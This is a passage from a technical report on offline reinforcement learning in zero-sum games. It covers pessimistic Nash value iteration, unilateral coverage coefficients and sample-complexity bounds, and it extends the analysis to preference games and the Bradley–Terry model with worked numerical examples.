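The first inequality holds because no entry of L exceeds the true payoff. The equality holds because νL is the min player's best response to μ̂ in the lower game. The next line holds because μ̂ is also the max player's best response to νL in the lower game, so switching to μ* cannot raise the payoff. The line after that holds because an estimate is at most one width below the true payoff, and the entry in L is at most one width below the estimate. The last line holds because μ* earns at least v* against every opponent in the true game.

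The max player's loss is therefore at most 2w(μ*, νL). The argument is the same as for bandits, except that there is now an opponent. The bound depends on neither the learner's policy μ̂ nor any pair that the max player would play only by deviating from μ*.

The same steps in the upper game show that the min player's loss is at most 2w(μU, ν*), so

Gap(μ̂, ν̂) ≤ 2w(μ*, νL) + 2w(μU, ν*).

Both terms are widths along unilateral deviations, which is why unilateral coverage is sufficient. In the example where (a2, b2) is missing, both terms are 2 × 0.05 = 0.10, and neither includes the width of 1/2 at the missing pair. When (a2, b1) is missing, the first term is still 0.10, but the second is 2 × 1/2 = 1. A gap cannot exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative. The interval is tighter, with a length of 0.60.

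The bound contains only one deviation by each player, but we can't know in advance which one, because νL and μU depend on the data. These deviations also tend to fall on poorly covered pairs. A rarely recorded pair has a low entry in L and a high entry in U, so the min player of the lower game and the max player of the upper game tend to choose it. A guarantee that holds for every game therefore needs data on all the deviations. Zhong and colleagues point out that the method adapts to the relevant pairs without needing them specified, and that irrelevant records do not harm the bound.

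However, the deviations do not all need equally precise estimates. In the first worked example, the interval stays at [0.20, 0.30] even if the widths at (a1, b2) and (a2, b1) grow from 0.05 to as much as 0.30. Both deviations are so bad for the player making them that a rough estimate is enough to rule them out. By the bandit formula, 29 records of each would be enough, compared with 1,015 for the equilibrium pair. Zhang and colleagues make the same point with a game of three actions per player. Once the data show that the deviations are worse, only the precision at the equilibrium pair limits the result.

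The proof uses the widths to keep estimation errors on the safe side, but KL regularization can also limit the effect of estimation errors. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) and *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prove guarantees for KL-regularized games under unilateral coverage without subtracting any width.

### Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration

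In a Markov game, an action also affects the next state, so the value of a pair of actions depends on later play. Cui and Du's algorithm, Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration, therefore works backwards from the last step. At every state and step, it builds a lower and an upper table and solves both.

Let the game have H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, so that the total payoff from step h onwards is at most H − h + 1. The dataset contains n plays of the whole game. The algorithm starts by setting the lower and upper values after the last step to zero. At each earlier step it does the following for every state s:

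1. For each pair (a, b), it takes the recorded reward and adds the average lower value of the next states that followed (s, a, b) in the data.
2. It subtracts the confidence width, raises any negative result to 0, and enters the result in the lower table.
3. It builds the upper table in the same way from the upper values, adding the width and capping the result at H − h + 1.
4. It solves both tables. The value of the lower game becomes the lower value of s, and the value of the upper game becomes the upper value of s.

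When it reaches step 1, the algorithm returns the max player's policies from all the lower games and the min player's policies from all the upper games.

A deviation missing from the data late in the game can widen the intervals at every state that leads to it, because uncertainty passes backwards through the values. Suppose a pair at step 1 gives no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a state with interval [0.20, 0.30] or one with interval [0.20, 0.80]. The average interval is [0.20, 0.55]. If the width for the pair at step 1 is 0.05, subtracting and adding it gives 0.15 in the pessimistic table and 0.60 in the optimistic one.

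The width in the basic version depends only on how often the pair appears:

w(s, a, b) = 4H √(ln(HSAB/δ) / max(n(s, a, b), 1)),

where S, A and B are the numbers of states and of each player's actions, and n(s, a, b) is the number of records of the pair at that state and step. If there are no records, the width exceeds any possible payoff, so the entries become 0 and H − h + 1, the extreme values of the matrix construction. The formula is chosen to make the proof work and is very cautious. With ten steps, 100 states, five actions per player and δ = 0.05, a pair with 10,000 records still has a width of about 1.4, on a scale from 0 to 10.

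The algorithm also splits the data at random into H equal parts and uses a separate part for each step. The width bounds the error in an average of next-state values, and the standard inequality for such errors requires those values to be independent of the records being averaged. If every step used the same records, a lucky draw could affect both the next-state values and the frequencies used to average them. Splitting removes this dependence, but each step has only 1/H of the data, which makes the widths √H times larger.

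The guarantee has the same structure as in the matrix game. Cui and Du first show that, with high probability, every estimate in steps 1 to 3 is within its width of the value it would have if the rewards and transition probabilities were known. They then show, by induction from the game's last step, that the lower value of a state never exceeds what μ̂ guarantees from that state on. If this holds at step h + 1, then no entry in the lower table at step h exceeds the true payoff against a best-responding opponent, so the bound also holds at step h.

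Finally, they compare the lower value with the payoff of (μ*, νL), where νL now collects the min player's policies from all the lower games. At each state, the equilibrium of the lower table gives the same inequality as before, in which switching from μ̂ to μ* cannot raise the lower payoff. The difference at step h is therefore at most twice the width at the pair played, plus the difference at the next state. Repeating this to the end of the game gives

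loss of μ̂ ≤ 2 × expected sum of the widths over all H steps when (μ*, νL) is played.

The expectation is over play in the true game, so it includes the states to which a deviating min player can lead play. The data must cover those states and the actions taken there. The bound for the min player is symmetric, with the expectation taken under (μU, ν*). Converting the sum of widths into a number of records requires a measure of coverage, which the next section discusses.

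The computation requires only two linear programs per state and step. Cui and Du note that approximate solutions suffice, because an error of ε/H in each matrix game adds only O(ε) to the final gap.

### Narrower widths from the same records

The proof works with any width that covers the estimation error, so a narrower valid width improves the guarantee without changing the algorithm's logic. The basic width allows for the possibility that the value of the next state varies over the full range from 0 to H. If the next states are nearly equal in value, this is wasteful. A Bernstein width uses the observed variance of the next-state values instead, and has the form

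√(variance × log term / n(s, a, b)) + H × log term / n(s, a, b).

In the ten-step example with 10,000 records, the basic width is about 0.36 and the variance-based width is about 0.05 if the next-state values have a standard deviation of 1. Both figures ignore constants.

Cui and Du's second algorithm uses this width and wastes less data on splitting. It first runs the basic algorithm on a third of the records to get a rough lower value for every state. These reference values do not depend on the remaining records, so the algorithm can use the entire second third at every step to estimate their averages. It splits the last third into H parts and uses them to estimate only the difference between the improved values and the reference values. That difference is small, so it can be estimated accurately from a few records. The algorithm also keeps the reference entry whenever it is higher than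 the new lower entry, so the bounds are never worse than the reference.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* achieves a better guarantee with a simpler algorithm, called VI-LCB-Game. It covers games with no last step, where a discount factor γ reduces the weight of each further step. The lower values start at 0 and the upper values at 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible payoff. Each update brings both sets of tables closer to their final values by a factor of γ. With γ = 0.9 and 10,000 records, the formula for the number of updates gives 110. The lower and upper updates run separately, and at the end the algorithm takes one policy from each. Every update uses all the records and a width based on variance. The proof handles the resulting dependence by comparing the estimated game with versions of it in which part of the estimate has been replaced, so the data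 don't have to be split.

*Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus* uses one width for each policy pair instead of one for each action pair. When players mix, the errors of different action pairs partly cancel. If players choose equally often among four action pairs, each with a width of 0.05, the average width is 0.05, but the margin of error of the average payoff is about half that (before a correction for comparing many policies at once). An unseen action pair still adds the highest possible payoff, H, times the probability that the policies play it.

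### Widths when the pairs are too many to count

Counting records works only when the same state and actions recur. If states are prompts and actions are whole responses, almost every pair appears once or never. The learner must then infer the payoff of one pair from records of others, and the width must reflect how reliable that inference is.

Zhong and colleagues do this for linear games, writing φ(s, a, b) for the list of known features of a state and pair. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration, fits the lower and upper values by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalizes large coefficients. It then uses the width

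β √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ), where Λ = (sum of φφᵀ over the records) + I.

The matrix Λ measures how much data there is in each direction of the feature space, and β is a multiplier that grows with the number of features and steps. A pair's width is small when the records contain many pairs whose features point in similar directions. If each pair has its own separate feature, the width is again based on counts and equals β/√(1 + n), where n is the number of records of the pair. The rest of the algorithm is the same as for tables, with a lower and an upper matrix game at each state it encounters. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) states the resulting guarantee as twice the sum of the widths under the worst unilateral deviation.

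With features, the learner's estimate can have a narrow width even for a pair that never occurred. Suppose again that every payoff in Cui and Du's example is the sum of a row number and a column number. The unseen payoff is then 0.5. Its estimate combines the independent errors of the three observed pairs, so if those pairs have equally many records, its width is about √3 times theirs. If their width is 0.05, the learner returns (a2, b1) with the interval [0.41, 0.59].

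This interval is reliable only if the assumption behind it holds, and that assumption fails in both of Cui and Du's games. The true values, 0.25 and 0.75, both lie outside the interval, and (a2, b1) has a gap of 0.25 in each game. The count-based method would have returned a worse pair, but its interval would have been wide enough to contain both true values. The three observed payoffs fit the assumption perfectly even though it is false, so the learner needs some independent reason to believe the features are adequate.

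Zhang and colleagues use a version space, which works for any class of candidate functions, including nonlinear ones. In a one-step game, a candidate is a table of payoffs, and the learner keeps every candidate that fits the records almost as well as the best one. In a Markov game, a candidate predicts the future payoff from each state and action pair. For a given policy pair, the learner keeps a candidate if its prediction at each record roughly matches the reward plus its prediction at the next state. The tolerance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The lower value of a policy pair is the lowest payoff that any remaining candidate predicts from the start of the game, and the upper value is the highest.

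The idea comes from a single-agent method in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where Xie, Cheng and colleagues warn that too much pessimism can prevent the learner from finding good policies. Subtracting a width from each entry treats all the estimates as too high at once, which may not be true under any candidate. Suppose only two candidates fit the data. One gives payoffs of 0.2 at (a1, b1) and 0.6 at (a1, b2), and the other gives 0.6 and 0.2. The lowest value of each entry is 0.2, so a1 appears to earn only 0.2 against an opponent that mixes evenly between b1 and b2. The payoff is 0.4 under both candidates, so the lowest estimate over the version space is also 0.4.

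For two-player zero-sum games, Zhang and colleagues then apply the lower and upper construction to a much larger table, whose rows and columns are whole policies and whose entries are the lower and upper values of policy pairs. For any max player's policy μ and min player's policy ν, the duality gap is at most the highest upper value of any policy against ν, minus the lowest lower value of any policy against μ. The first term depends only on ν and the second only on μ, so the learner can minimize the bound by choosing each policy separately. In games with more players, or with interests that are not strictly opposed, the terms generally don't separate this way, so Zhang and colleagues minimize a similar bound over all the policies jointly.

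The method requires a search over every candidate function for every policy pair. Zhang and colleagues call their results information-theoretic, meaning they show what can be learned from a dataset without giving an efficient way to compute it. Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration and its linear version are easy to run, but they need either repeated records of the same pairs or features that describe the game correctly.

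## How is coverage measured, and how much data does learning take?

The guarantee for Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration is a sum of confidence widths along a unilateral deviation, so the number of records needed depends on how often a deviation plays each pair and how often that pair appears in the data. Cui and Du compare these two frequencies with one number, the coverage coefficient C*.

### The unilateral coverage coefficient

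Let d_h(s, a, b; μ, ν) be the probability that play under the policies μ and ν reaches state s at step h and that the players then choose a and b. Let ρ_h(s, a, b) be the probability of the same event under the behaviour policy. For an equilibrium pair (μ*, ν*), consider the ratios

d_h(s, a, b; μ*, ν) / ρ_h(s, a, b) and d_h(s, a, b; μ, ν*) / ρ_h(s, a, b)

for every step, state and action pair, and for all policies μ and ν. The largest of these ratios measures how thinly the data cover the equilibrium and its deviations. If a game has several equilibria, C* is the value for the best-covered one. It is finite exactly when the data satisfy unilateral coverage.

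In Game 1 of the lower bound, the only equilibrium pair is (a1, b1). Suppose the data contain (a1, b1), (a1, b2) and (a2, b1) equally often. If the min player deviates to b2, the players choose (a1, b2) with probability 1, while its frequency in the data is 1/3, so the ratio is 3. The other two pairs also have a ratio of 3, so C* = 3. Cui and Du's dataset contains (a2, b2) instead of (a2, b1), so the ratio at (a2, b1) is 1/0 and C* is infinite.

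A mixed equilibrium tends to lower the ratios, because when one player deviates, the other still mixes, and each pair is played less often. In the game with payoffs 0.8 and 0 in row a1 and 0.2 and 0.6 in row a2, the max player's equilibrium policy chooses a2 two thirds of the time. If the data contain all four pairs equally often, the largest ratio is (2/3) / (1/4), or about 2.7.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* points out that C* is never smaller than the number of actions of either player. For each of the min player's B actions, the probabilities that μ* gives to the pairs containing that action sum to one, so the total over all pairs is B. The data's probabilities sum to one over all pairs, so the ratio of μ*'s probability to the data's must be B or more for at least one pair. In a bandit, the coefficient can be close to 1, because nearly all the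 data can come from the best arm.

In a game with several steps, a deviation can also lead to states that are rare in the data. Suppose the min player can reach some state with certainty by deviating, and that this state appears in two per cent of the plays in the data, split equally among four action pairs. Each pair then appears in 0.5 per cent of plays. If the max player's equilibrium policy always picks the same action at that state, C* is at least 1/0.005 = 200, even if equilibrium play never reaches the state.

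C* depends on the worst ratio, so it can exaggerate how much data a particular game needs. In the earlier worked example on Game 1, 29 records of each deviation gave the same result as 1,015. Using 29 cuts the dataset to about a third of its size but raises C* from 3 to 37.

### How the duality gap shrinks with more data

Suppose the dataset records n plays of a game with S states, H steps, A actions for the max player and B for the min player, and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. Cui and Du prove four bounds on the duality gap of the learned policies, all of which hold with high probability. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

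| Data and game | Duality gap is at most | Minimum n |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral coverage, basic width | √(C*·SABH⁵ / n) | none |
| Unilateral coverage, variance-based width | √(C*·SABH³ / n) | C*·SABH⁴ |
| Uniform coverage, variance-based width | √(H³ / (n·d_m)) | H⁴ / d_m |
| Unilateral coverage, turn-based game, variance-based width | √(C*·SH³ / n) | C*·SH⁴ |

Here d_m is the probability of the rarest combination of state and action pair at any step of the data. All four bounds shrink as 1/√n, so halving the gap takes four times as much data. (Work from 2026 on KL-regularized games obtains rates of order 1/n.)

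For example, in a game with ten steps, ten states and five actions per player, and data with C* = 10, this formula gives the number of plays needed to bring the gap down to about 0.32, on a scale from 0 to 10. The basic width needs 2.5 billion plays and the variance-based width needs 25 million. The variance-based bound requires at least 25 million plays to hold, so it gives no guarantee with fewer plays, even for a larger gap. These numbers are useful only for comparison, because the proof for the basic width has a constant of 64 in front of each player's loss, which would multiply the required number of plays by several thousand.

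The variance-based method removes two factors of H. It removes one because the variances of the next state's value add up to at most H² over a whole play, and the other because it does not split all its data into H parts.

### Where the factor AB comes from

The number of action pairs AB enters the first two bounds through one step of the proof. Consider a single time step and leave out constants. The expected width along a deviation is the sum, over all states and action pairs, of the probability d that the deviation produces them times the width H/√(nρ). By the definition of C*, ρ is at least d/C*, so

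sum of d · H/√(nρ) ≤ H √(C* / n) · (sum of √d).

The probabilities d add up to one, but their square roots can add up to much more. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the square roots is at most the square root of the number of nonzero terms. For example, this sum is 1 if one pair has probability 1, and 100 if 10,000 pairs have probability 1/10,000 each.

In a single-agent problem, some optimal policy chooses one action at each state, so at most S terms are nonzero. The same is true in a turn-based game, which always has an equilibrium without mixing. When the players move simultaneously, both may have to mix, so all SAB terms can be positive. This gives the factor SAB under the root.

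The bound for uniform coverage avoids this step. Every width is at most H/√(n·d_m), so the average is too, however many pairs the players use. The number of pairs still affects the bound through d_m. The SAB probabilities add up to one, so they cannot all exceed 1/(SAB), and 1/d_m is at least SAB.

Cui and Du showed that their bound is tight in C*, S and H. If the min player has only one action, the game is a single-agent problem, so the single-agent lower bound of √(C*·SH³ / n) also applies to games. They left open whether the factor AB was necessary.

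### From AB to A + B

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* shows that it is not. The central idea is easiest to see in a one-step game. The earlier proof compared the learner's policy μ̂ with the equilibrium policy μ* against νL, the min player's equilibrium policy in the lower game, which may be mixed. Let ν0 instead be the single action of the min player that is worst for μ* in the lower game. Then

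payoff that μ̂ guarantees ≥ vL ≥ L(μ*, ν0) ≥ V(μ*, ν0) − 2w(μ*, ν0) ≥ v* − 2w(μ*, ν0).

The second inequality holds because vL is the most that any policy can guarantee in the lower game, and μ* guarantees L(μ*, ν0). The other inequalities hold for the same reasons as before. The opponent now uses one action, so at most A pairs have positive probability at each state. The max player's loss therefore grows with √A instead of √(AB), and the min player's loss grows with √B. The square of √A + √B is at most 2(A + B).

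The published theorem concerns discounted games, which have no last step. Its dataset consists of N independent records of single moves, so N is not directly comparable with n, which counts whole plays. The effective number of steps is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For γ of at least 1/2, each player's loss is at most ε with high probability once N is of order

C_clip · S(A + B) / ((1 − γ)³ ε²),

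up to a logarithmic factor. The duality gap is then at most 2ε. C_clip is a modified coverage coefficient. The theorem holds for any ε up to the largest possible payoff, 1/(1 − γ), so it has no separate minimum dataset size of the kind in the table.

With 100 actions for each player, A + B is 200, compared with 10,000 for AB. The A + B factor multiplies a coverage coefficient, and C* is at least 100 in such a game, so (A + B) · C* is at least 20,000. This means 200 records per state may not be enough, even for a rough answer.

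The modified coefficient, C_clip, lowers this figure. It replaces each probability d in the definition of C* with the smaller of d and 1/(S(A + B)). Once a deviation plays a pair with at least this probability, playing it more often does not increase the coefficient. C_clip is never larger than C*, so clipping can reduce how much data each pair needs. The data must still contain every necessary pair, because C_clip is infinite if one is missing.

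In the three-pair example, the cap is 1/4 and C_clip is (1/4) / (1/3) = 0.75. So (A + B) · C_clip is 3, the number of pairs the learner needs to know about, while (A + B) · C* is 12. Clipping can make a large difference when the players have many actions, though the paper calls it a slight relaxation. The table below compares two one-step games with 100 actions per player, leaving out constants, logarithms and the effective number of steps.

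| Quantity | Equilibrium is one pair; data spread evenly over its row and column | Both players mix evenly over all actions; data spread evenly over all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the data | 199 | 10,000 |
| C* | 199 | 100 |
| AB · C* | 1,990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| (A + B) · C* | 39,800 | 20,000 |
| C_clip | 0.995 | 50 |
| (A + B) · C_clip | 199 | 10,000 |

In both games, the last row equals the number of pairs in the data. The figure for the mixed equilibrium is AB again, but this reflects the size of the table the players use. It also matches the bound for uniform coverage, where 1/d_m is 10,000.

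The same paper proves a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors. If N is smaller than a constant times

C_clip · S(A + B) / ((1 − γ)³ ε² log(A + B)),

then for every learner there is a game and a dataset distribution with that value of C_clip in which the expected duality gap is at least ε. The proof uses a family of games that differ in a string of max{A, B} binary choices, and bounds the probability that a learner can identify each choice from the data.

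The lower bound requires at least two states and two actions per player, γ of at least 2/3, a sufficiently small ε, and C_clip of at least 2AB/(S(A + B)). The last condition means S(A + B) · C_clip is at least 2AB, so all the games the bound covers need at least on the order of AB records. The result therefore settles the rate for data spread over much of the table. It does not apply to games like the one in the first column above, where C_clip is far below the required minimum.

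### One width per strategy, and games with many players

*Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus* obtains A + B by a different route, at about the same time, through the widths for whole policy pairs mentioned earlier. At state s, the width for μ and ν is roughly

H √(K · sum of μ(a)² ν(b)² / n(s, a, b)),

where the sum is over the pairs in the data, and K is a correction for comparing many policies at once. If the learner considers all mixed policies, K is of order A + B. The pair-by-pair method would use H times the sum of μ(a) ν(b) / √n(s, a, b).

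Suppose both players mix evenly over 100 actions and every pair of actions has the same number of records. Averaging over the 10,000 pairs divides the error by 100, and the correction multiplies it by √200, or about 14, so the strategy-wise width is about one seventh of the pair-by-pair width. If each player uses a single action, there is no averaging, and the strategy-wise width is about 14 times the pair-by-pair width.

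The bound on the duality gap is √(C*·S(A + B)H⁴ / n). It has one more factor of H under the root than Cui and Du's variance-based bound, and the paper suggests that variance-based widths would remove it. If the learner chooses only from a list of candidate policies, the logarithm of the list's length replaces A + B. With 1,000 candidates, this term is about 7 instead of 200. The guarantee is then relative to the best candidate, so it is useful only if the list contains a good one.

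These widths make the lower game harder to solve, because the lower value is no longer a simple average of table entries and the game may have no equilibrium pair. The learner can still find the max player's policy whose worst-case lower value is highest. The worst response to any max player policy is a single action, and the lower value is concave in the max player's probabilities, so standard gradient methods work.

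The gain is potentially much greater in games with many players, whose interests need not be strictly opposed. Ten players with ten actions each have 10 billion joint actions, but only 100 individual actions. A pair-by-pair method extended to such a game would have the first number in its bound. For m players with A_1, …, A_m actions, the strategy-wise bound on the total gain from deviating is

m √(C*·S²H⁴(A_1 + … + A_m) / n),

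again leaving out constants and logarithms. Here C* covers deviations by any one player while all the others keep to equilibrium. The learner computes a pessimistic value of each joint policy for every player, and an optimistic value of that player's best deviation. It returns the joint policy for which the differences add up to the least. The extra factor of S arises because the estimates must be valid for all joint policies simultaneously.

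However, the bound in terms of C* holds only if n is at least about 8/p_min, times a logarithm, where p_min is the smallest positive probability in the data distribution. This condition brings back the exponential growth in some games. If all ten players mix over all their actions at equilibrium, unilateral coverage requires all 10 billion joint actions, so p_min is at most one in 10 billion. With fewer records, most joint actions are unseen, and the algorithm adds the highest possible payoff for each of them. The number of joint actions then sets a minimum dataset size, but it no longer multiplies 1/ε². If the equilibrium is a single joint action, the data need to contain only 91 joint actions, and the minimum can be small.

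The computation is also difficult, because in the worst case the algorithm has to go through every candidate joint policy. This is consistent with the known hardness of computing equilibria in such games, even when the payoffs are known. According to the paper, its result does not contradict Rubinstein's 2016 proof that learning these equilibria can take exponentially many samples, because the coverage assumption gives the learner information about where the equilibrium is, which that proof does not allow.

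### Covering features instead of pairs

All these bounds grow with the number of states and actions. For linear games, Zhong and colleagues instead measure coverage by relative uncertainty, which depends on the widths rather than on a ratio of probabilities. Each equilibrium is assigned the expected sum over all steps of √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ) under the worst unilateral deviation from it, where φ and Λ are the features and the data matrix defined earlier. Relative uncertainty is the smallest of these values over all equilibria. The duality gap is at most 4β times the relative uncertainty, where β is the multiplier in the width.

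In their three-by-three game A, every pair has a separate feature and the equilibrium is (a2, b2). Relative uncertainty is 1/√(1 + n*), where n* is the number of records of the rarest pair in the equilibrium row and column. If 900 records are spread evenly over all nine pairs, n* is 100 and relative uncertainty is about 0.10. If they are spread evenly over only the five pairs in that row and column, n* is 180 and relative uncertainty is about 0.07. If one of the five is missing, relative uncertainty is 1 however many records the others have. C* would be infinite in this case, and neither measure gives a useful guarantee, because a relative uncertainty of 1 makes the bound 4β, which exceeds any possible gap.

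Relative uncertainty relaxes C* in two respects. The data can cover a pair it does not contain if that pair shares features with recorded pairs. The definition also uses the actual records, so it does not require a fixed behaviour policy. Whoever collects the data may change the policy along the way, or even choose the actions adversarially.

Zhong and colleagues assume that there are k features and that the data cover the features of each deviation in proportion to how often it produces them. They prove a bound on the gap of order k^(3/2) H² / √n, which does not contain S, A or B. If the data are informative in every direction of the feature space, the bound improves to kH² / √n. The result also applies to ordinary tables, with one feature for each state and action pair, but Cui and Du's bound is stronger there because it uses variance-based widths.

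The lower bound shows that relative uncertainty is the right measure of coverage only up to the factor β, which grows in proportion to kH, the number of features times the number of steps. With 100 features and ten steps, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

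## What must be compared when the game is made of human preferences?

The bounds so far treat every cell of the payoff table as a separate unknown. In a preference game, P(a, b) = 1 − P(b, a) and every cell on the diagonal equals one half. This halves the number of comparisons that the data must contain, but the learner still needs data on deviations. When the equilibrium is a single response, data on the equilibrium pair adds no information, because that pair lies on the diagonal.

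### What the symmetry changes

In a general game, unilateral coverage has two requirements, that the data cover each player's deviations from the equilibrium. In a preference game, both players can use the same equilibrium policy π*, and comparing a with b gives evidence about both P(a, b) and P(b, a). The two requirements therefore become one, and the data must include comparisons of each response that π* uses with every other response. Zhang and colleagues draw unilateral coverage in a matrix game as a cross centred on the equilibrium, and in a preference game both arms of the cross hold the same information.

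Suppose that response A beats every other response more than half the time. The equilibrium pair is then (A, A), on the diagonal of the preference table. Comparing A with itself teaches the learner nothing, because it already knows that an annotator will pick each copy half the time. Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015) make the same point about online learning in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*. An online learner must compare the best response with itself to keep its losses small, but these comparisons do not help it tell one preference table from another. Single-policy coverage requires data only on (A, A), so a dataset can satisfy it and contain no information about the preferences.

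Data on a mixed equilibrium are more useful. In the Sunday example, the equilibrium policy gives each of the three answers one third of the time, so two draws from it differ two thirds of the time. Records of the equilibrium pair include all the comparisons the learner needs because the equilibrium uses every answer. If there were a fourth answer that the equilibrium never gave, those records would contain no comparisons with it.

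The learner also knows before it sees any data that the value of a preference game is one half, so it only has to find a policy that guarantees this value. The lower game alone gives a policy for both players, and that policy's shortfall is at most 1/2 − vL, where vL is the lower game's value.

### Three responses and one missing comparison

Cui and Du's lower bound does not apply directly to preferences, because their tables lack the symmetry that preferences require. Their argument still works with three responses, as the following pair of games shows. The example is original to this report.

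Annotators compare A with B and C with B as often as the learner likes, but never A with C. A and C each beat B three times in four. These results fit both game 1, in which A would beat C three times in four, and game 2, in which C would beat A three times in four.

| Game 1: win rate of row over column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| C | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

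| Game 2: win rate of row over column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| C | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

The equilibrium policy always answers A in game 1 and always answers C in game 2. The data contain two of the three possible comparisons and look the same in both games, so the learner returns the same policy in both. Let a, b and c be the probabilities that this policy gives to A, B and C.

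In game 1, an opponent can always answer A. The policy then wins at rate a/2 + b/4 + c/4 = 1/4 + a/4, so

shortfall in game 1 ≥ 1/4 − a/4.

In game 2, an opponent can always answer C, and the policy wins at rate 1/4 + c/4, so

shortfall in game 2 ≥ 1/4 − c/4.

The two lower bounds add up to 1/2 − (a + c)/4. Since a + c is at most 1, the sum is at least 1/4, so at least one shortfall is 1/8 or more. The duality gap is twice the shortfall, so it is at least 1/4 in one of the games, the same figure as in Cui and Du's example. More comparisons of the other two pairs would not change this.

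A learner that answers A half the time and C half the time has a shortfall of exactly 1/8 in both games, so no better guarantee is possible. The pessimistic method finds this policy. It sets both P(A, C) and P(C, A) to 0 in the lower game, where the best policy is an even mix of A and C as long as the observed pairs have some confidence width. In Cui and Du's games, the method missed the even mix because it chose the two players' policies separately. Here it certifies a shortfall of at most 1/4, twice the true value, because it allows for the possibility that one response always loses to the other.

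The size of the error depends on how lopsided the missing comparison could be. If A wins it at rate 1/2 + g in game 1 and C wins it at the same rate in game 2, the same steps give a lower bound of g/2 on the error. The error is therefore at least 1/4 if either side could win every time, and at least 0.05 if the win rate is known only to lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Real margins can be small. In a table of six search engine ranking functions reproduced by Komiyama and colleagues, the best function beats the others 54 to 61 per cent of the time. But a learner without data on a comparison can't usually rule out a large margin.

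### What the Bradley–Terry model would fill in

Neither game has a cycle, since the ranking is A, C, B in game 1 and C, A, B in game 2. Both games also satisfy stochastic transitivity, which some early online algorithms assume. It requires that if i beats j and j beats k, then i beats k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. Assuming that people's preferences are consistently ordered would therefore not help the learner.

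The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent either game. If A beats B three times in four, the model sets R(A) − R(B) to ln 3. C also beats B three times in four, so R(C) = R(A), and the model predicts that A and C each beat the other half the time. Any model in which the win rate depends only on the score difference, and always rises with it, makes the same prediction.

A score gives each response one number that applies against every opponent, so comparisons with B measure A and C on a common scale. The learner can then work out P(A, C) from P(A, B) and P(C, B). If each observed pair has n records, the margin of error on P(A, C) is about 1.6 times what n direct comparisons of A with C would give. A general preference function has no common scale, so P(A, C) could be anything from 0 to 1 whatever P(A, B) and P(C, B) are.

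The Bradley–Terry model reduces the number of unknowns by more as the number of responses grows. One hundred responses form 4,950 pairs. Under the model, 99 score differences determine all of the win rates, and data on any 99 pairs that link all the responses are enough to estimate them. Without the model, each pair's win rate is a separate unknown.

The model's prediction is wrong in both games. A learner that uses it rates A and C equally and may always answer C, which has a shortfall of 1/4 in game 1. The scores fit both observed win rates perfectly, so only a comparison of A with C could reveal the error.

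### When a missing comparison is fatal

Cui and Du's theorem allows exceptions, but a stronger result holds for preference games in which one response strictly beats all the others. If the data lack a comparison between that response and even one other, no learner can guarantee a small shortfall, however many records it has.

Suppose that A beats every other response at a rate of at least 1/2 + m, and that nobody has compared A with C. A policy that answers A with probability p wins against A at a rate of at most 1/2 − (1 − p)m, so its shortfall from 1/2 is at least (1 − p)m. A second game, identical except that C always beats A, would produce the same data. There, an opponent that always answers C wins whenever the policy answers A, so the shortfall is at least p − 1/2. A policy that does well in the first game must answer A almost every time, so it loses to C almost every time in the second.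 Balancing the two bounds shows that any policy has a shortfall of at least m/(2 + 2m) in one of the games, which is about 0.045 when m = 0.1.

The earlier exception relied on an equilibrium pair with the highest possible payoff, so no unseen deviation could improve on it. That cannot happen in a preference game because the equilibrium payoff is one half, which leaves room for an unseen response to do better.

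A learner can sometimes find a mixed equilibrium even when some comparisons are missing. Suppose the Sunday example has a fourth answer, D, which is to fill in a tax return. A and B always beat D, and nobody has compared C with D. The even mix of A, B and C wins at least two thirds of the time against D, even if D always beats C, and exactly half the time against each of A, B and C. Its shortfall is therefore zero whatever the missing win rate is. This mix is the only equilibrium policy, so the missing comparison between C and D violates unilateral coverage, but the learner can still solve the game.

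An assumption about the preferences can also replace missing comparisons. Komiyama and colleagues assume that a Condorcet winner exists, so a learner can rule out a response by showing that some other response beats it. In their example with four responses, the first beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, and the other three form a cycle in which each beats the next 90 per cent of the time. According to their formula, ruling out these three by comparing them with each other takes about 18 times fewer comparisons than comparing each with the winner. The learner could then name the winner without having compared it with anything.

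Without the assumption that a Condorcet winner exists, the same records also fit a game in which the first response loses to all the others and the equilibrium is an even mix of the responses in the cycle. The assumption would not help in the three-response example, because both games there have a Condorcet winner.

### How many pairs the data must contain

Suppose there are K possible responses to a prompt and the equilibrium policy uses s of them. The data must compare each of those s responses with the K − s others, and also with each other. The number of pairs is

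s(K − s) + s(s − 1)/2.

With 100 responses:

| Responses that the equilibrium uses | Pairs needed | Share of all 4,950 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 2% |
| 3 | 294 | 6% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100% |

A general game with 100 actions per player and a single-cell equilibrium needs data on 199 cells. The symmetry of a preference game removes the diagonal cell and half of the rest, leaving 99. The Bradley–Terry model also needed 99 pairs to estimate every win rate, but any 99 pairs that linked all the responses were enough. With general preferences, the data must cover the 99 pairs that include the best response, and which response is best isn't known in advance.

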